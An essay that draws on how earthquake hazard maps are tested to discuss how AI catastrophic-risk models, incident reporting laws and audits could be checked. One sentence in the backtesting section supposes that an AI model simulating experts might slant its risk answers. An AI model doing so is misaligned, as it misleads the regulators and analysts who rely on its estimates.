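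*Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (Hanks, Beroza and Toda, 2012) replies to an article by Stein, Geller and Liu, which repeated Geller's complaint that Japan's deadly earthquakes since 1979 had struck places with relatively low mapped probabilities. The reply argues that the critics confused where earthquakes occur with how likely strong shaking is at a given site.

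The distinction matters because low-hazard areas can be very large. If a tenth of a country has four times as many damaging earthquakes per square kilometre as the rest, the rest will still have 69% of them. Most of the country's damaging earthquakes would therefore occur in areas that a correct map shows as low-hazard. This is a better reply to Geller's count than to the Tohoku case, where the mapmakers had ruled out the earthquake that happened.

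### The arithmetic of testing

If a hazard map correctly assigns a 475-year return period to strong shaking at a site, that shaking has a 10% chance of occurring there in 50 years. If the mapmakers have underestimated the rate by a factor of three, the chance is 27%. In both cases, the most likely result is 50 years without such shaking.

Testers can learn much more by pooling sites. Across 100 independent sites, a correct 475-year map implies about 10.5 exceedances in 50 years, with a 4% chance of 17 or more. Testers could treat a count that high as evidence against the map. If the true rate were three times the mapped rate, they would almost certainly see at least 17 exceedances. If it were one and a half times the mapped rate, they would see that many only about 41% of the time, so they would miss the error more often than not.

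Real sites are not independent, because one large earthquake can shake many of them. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito, 2023) accounted for this when it compared three rival maps with records from 143 stations between 1973 and 2019. For each map, it calculated how many exceedances to expect across all the stations, allowing for a 9% chance that a station had failed to record an earthquake. Just 39 earthquakes caused all the recorded exceedances, which occurred at 64 stations.

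The three maps were hardly distinguishable on nearly 50 years of national records, although their values for the same return period can differ by more than 35% at a site like L'Aquila. Italian officials had delayed adopting a new map while experts argued about such differences.

Even a correct earthquake hazard map can look wrong for a long time. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) simulated earthquakes using a map's own assumptions, so the map was correct by construction. The simulated shaking agreed with the map on average, but individual histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes produced shaking far above the mapped level. They distinguish verification, which is checking whether the mapmakers carried out the method correctly, from validation, which is checking whether the map forecasts real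 shaking. Their simulations support verification but can't validate the map.

For longer records, researchers use old written accounts of damage. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) compiles comparisons from five regions. The table compares the share of sites that the Poisson law predicts would have at least one exceedance with the share that did.

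| Region | Length of record | Return period of map | Expected share of sites | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 years | 475 years | 29% | 6% |
| Nepal | 379 years | 475 years | 55% | 7% |
| Japan | 510 years | 475 years | 66% | 27% |
| France | 507 years | 475 years | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 years | 2,500 years | 33% | 3% |

The critics had complained that maps showed too little danger, but here every map seemed to show too much. Both could be true, because the critics started from disasters, whereas these comparisons also include the many places where little happened. Stein and his co-authors themselves acknowledged in 2012 that looking only at large earthquakes is biased against the maps.

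Much of the gap came from how researchers compared the maps with the records. Maps give shaking in physical units, while historical accounts describe cracked walls and fallen chimneys, so researchers need an equation to convert one into the other. The usual equations work for average shaking but overstate the damage from the unusually strong shaking that matters most in hazard maps. Correcting this in California reduced the gap by 40% to 70%. Salditch and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic fault in the mapping method, although the correction would still leave 7 to 13 percentage points of California's gap unexplained.

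A useful hazard map should also perform better than a simpler one. Geller argued that a map showing the same hazard everywhere in Japan would be preferable to the official one. In *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*, Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) then used the 510-year record to compare the official maps with uniform maps and with maps whose values they had shuffled at random. A detailed AI risk model should likewise be compared with simpler ones, because a model with more detail can fit past data closely and still forecast badly.

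### What can be pooled for AI

Pooling AI models doesn't provide enough evidence to test a limit on catastrophes. Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. Twenty models in use for ten years provide 200 model-years of data. Even if the true risk were 100 times the limit, the chance of seeing no such attack in that time would be 90%. The models also share training methods and attackers, so they are less independent than Italian recording stations.

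Smaller harms are common enough to count. Suppose a risk model predicts these yearly numbers of AI-enabled cyberattacks:

| Cost of attack | Predicted number a year | Observed in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 200 | 260 |
| Over $10 million | 20 | 27 |
| Over $100 million | 2 | 3 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.2 | 0 |

If the attacks are independent, the number in the top row would normally vary by about 14 either way, so an excess of 60 shows that the estimate there is too low. The bottom row provides almost no evidence about its estimate, because a year without a billion-dollar attack would be 82% likely if the prediction were right.

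To correct the bottom row, an analyst has to assume that the rates of small and large attacks rise together. Seismologists make a similar assumption when they use small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones, and Mulargia and colleagues warn that the estimate depends heavily on the largest earthquake the seismologists think possible. Criminologists have no law for cyberattacks that is as well established, and small attacks could become more common while the largest stayed rare.

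Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing individual steps in a risk model with randomised trials, for example by giving some novice hackers access to an AI model and comparing their results with those of a group without it. If, in the risk model, AI doubles the chance of completing a step from 10% to 20%, a trial with about 200 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. For a whole attack whose chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group.

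Steps are therefore much cheaper to test than complete attacks. But a trial can't show whether the analyst has left out a step, or how many criminals will try the attack. Volunteers may also give up sooner than someone who expects to earn a million dollars.

Forecasters can build up a record on questions that resolve within months, such as how many attacks will cost over $10 million this year. Stein and his co-authors propose a score for earthquake maps, borrowed from weather forecasting, that would work here too:

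skill = 1 − (forecast's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

Suppose a forecaster predicts 50, 30 and 10 attacks on three industries, and the actual numbers are 60, 20 and 15. The forecaster's mean squared error is 75. A baseline that repeats last year's figures of 40, 40 and 10 has an error of 275, so the forecaster's skill score is 1 − 75/275, or about 0.73. A forecaster who only copied last year's figures would score zero, even if those figures were close to the actual numbers.

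Ranges need testing as well. When experts say they are 98% sure that a value lies within a range, they should be wrong about one time in 50. Stein and colleagues cite research that found that, in many applications, the value fell outside the range in 20% to 45% of cases. If AI experts are equally overconfident, a regulator who relies on the 95th percentile of their estimates is being far less cautious than it appears.

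Good scores on ordinary questions don't guarantee good estimates of catastrophes. If 1,000 separate events each have a 0.3% chance of happening, about three should happen, but if the chance is 0.03%, most likely none will. Reliably checking whether a forecaster's 0.3% should have been 0.03% would therefore take roughly 1,000 comparable questions about AI disasters, and nobody has that many.

### Missing records and tests in hindsight

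Analysts can also backtest a risk model by checking whether it would have predicted past events. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected this to be hard even for cyberattacks, because sources disagree widely about how much damage an attack did. In the example above, a consistent error in damage figures could move dozens of attacks across the $1 million line. The risk model would then look faulty because the records were wrong, much as the conversion equations made the earthquake maps look faulty.

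The workshop participants also worried about biased reporting, including developers who publicise their successes but not their failures. Analysts can sometimes estimate what is missing by comparing two lists. If insurers know of 40 attacks and the police know of 30, with ten on both lists, the insurers know of a third of the attacks the police know about. If they also know of a third of all attacks, the total is about 120, twice the 60 on the two lists. The true total could be higher, because large or public attacks are more likely to be on both lists.

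Even a better record of attacks would not show how many would have happened without AI, and that number will get harder to estimate as criminals come to use AI routinely. Researchers therefore have a reason to run trials soon, while they can still find volunteers who learned their skills without AI.

Hindsight can make a poor model look good. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a new map showed about four times as much hazard on the fault that had just broken. The higher figure may be correct, but the earthquake that prompted it can't also be used to test it. Stein and colleagues recommend that mapmakers publish each map with a statement of how they will test it, and that other groups test it too. AI companies could likewise set their forecasts and scoring rules before the forecast year begins.

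AI models that simulate experts, as in SaferAI's cyber study, are especially hard to backtest because they may have read about an attack in training, so a correct "prediction" could be memory. Testing them only on events after their training would solve that problem. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, since the system estimating the danger is of the same kind as the one that may be dangerous. A capable model might even slant its answers, which testing on later events would not solve.

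Some checks don't require a record of attacks. An outsider can repeat the calculation, vary each uncertain input across its range, and see whether the same safeguards still rank as most useful. Two risk models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold, while both models still show that stopping theft of an AI model's files would help more than filtering its answers. A company could then act on the ranking, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether the risk was above or below 1% a year.

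### What the new laws will reveal

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies help check what they say. Singer and colleagues warn that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how officials will sort through it.

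SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to do so within 72 hours from the start of 2027. The shorter deadline helps officials respond, but a report written after three days may not yet establish the cause or the damage. A corrected report six months later could be more useful for estimating risk.

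Officials will probably receive few reports. If they receive three in a year, the true yearly rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, even if companies report every incident. Officials also need to know how much people used each model. A company with six incidents in three billion tasks has a lower rate than one with two incidents in half a billion, although it would look worse in a table of incident counts.

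Companies that watch their systems closely will find more incidents to report. A regulator that treats a high count as proof of a dangerous model would discourage them from looking, so it also needs to know how each company searches for incidents. A developer may be unable to see how people use downloaded models, so reports about those models would have to come from victims, police or security firms.

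Near misses could provide more data than disasters, but companies may fear lawsuits if they admit to them. The workshop participants suggested legal protection for reports made in good faith. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Such a system could collect reports of many more incidents than a law limited to critical ones, though voluntary reports would be a poor guide to how often incidents happen.

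Illinois will add yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Their value for estimating risk will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors who check only whether a company followed its own framework will learn little about whether its models are safe. If they can see every test, including those left out of the company's public report, they could find out whether it published only the reassuring results. They could also compare the previous year's forecasts with what happened, but by the end of 2030 each company would have had only three audits.

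### Who should make the estimates

In the United States, a public survey agency estimates the earthquake hazard, and separate committees decide how builders should use the estimates. In Japan, the Earthquake Research Committee of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, also a public body, has published and updated the *National Seismic Hazard Maps* since 2005. Neither body sells buildings, so neither would profit if a lower estimate made them cheaper to build. AI developers, however, mostly assess their own models and lose money if a high estimate delays a release.

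Experts widely recognise this conflict. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024 to say how much they agreed with statements about AI thresholds, and 166 took part. Respondents generally agreed that conflicts of interest could distort how thresholds are set and checked, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds, and did not want companies or governments to set them alone.

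The survey measures opinion, not how often companies skew their estimates in their own favor. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Participants also thought that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking, a problem that giving the task to an independent body wouldn't solve.

Unlike a developer, a public estimating body could apply one method to every company and combine data that competitors won't share with each other. But public bodies also make mistakes, as the Tohoku earthquake showed. Japan's committee had advice from some of the country's leading seismologists, many of whom shared the same wrong theory. Because the map was public, Geller could compare it with later earthquakes and argue that it was flawed. Outsiders couldn't check a secret government estimate of AI risk in this way.

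A public body could commission estimates from several groups and publish them side by side, to avoid relying on one theory. The workshop participants considered the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example, since it brings together many independent models. They noted that its need for consensus has left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals would also have a motive to push for low estimates, so the body would need to publish minority estimates as well as an average.

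Independent auditors are better placed to check a company's evidence. They can visit its offices, rerun its tests and confirm its calculations. They can't easily estimate how many criminals exist or how well hospitals defend their networks, and if 20 auditors each guessed, they would produce 20 different baselines. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Jackson and colleagues report a warning that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it also provides services to, and suggest research into assigning evaluators at random.

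Insurers lose money if they set the risk too low, which gives them a reason for accuracy that auditors and officials lack. They also collect claims, with dates and amounts, so they could help check estimates of common cyber losses. They have less reason to be accurate about catastrophes, because an insurer whose policies cap its payments at $500 million loses the same amount whether an attack does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. It is already hard to infer the probability of a rare attack from the price of terrorism cover.

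Some workshop participants thought that developers should build the basic risk models and outsiders should challenge them. That makes sense for an AI model's capabilities, which its developer knows best, but less sense for the number of attackers or the state of society's defences, which are the same for every company. A public body could estimate those once, from insurance claims and other records, and require every developer to use its figures. Auditors would then need to check only the parts specific to each AI model, and a company couldn't get a lower risk estimate by assuming fewer attackers.

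Public estimates could give attackers ideas, so the participants favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted organisations. Forecasts can be scored without those details. For example, a public body could predict 20 attacks costing over $10 million next year without explaining how to carry one out, and anyone could compare the prediction with the result.
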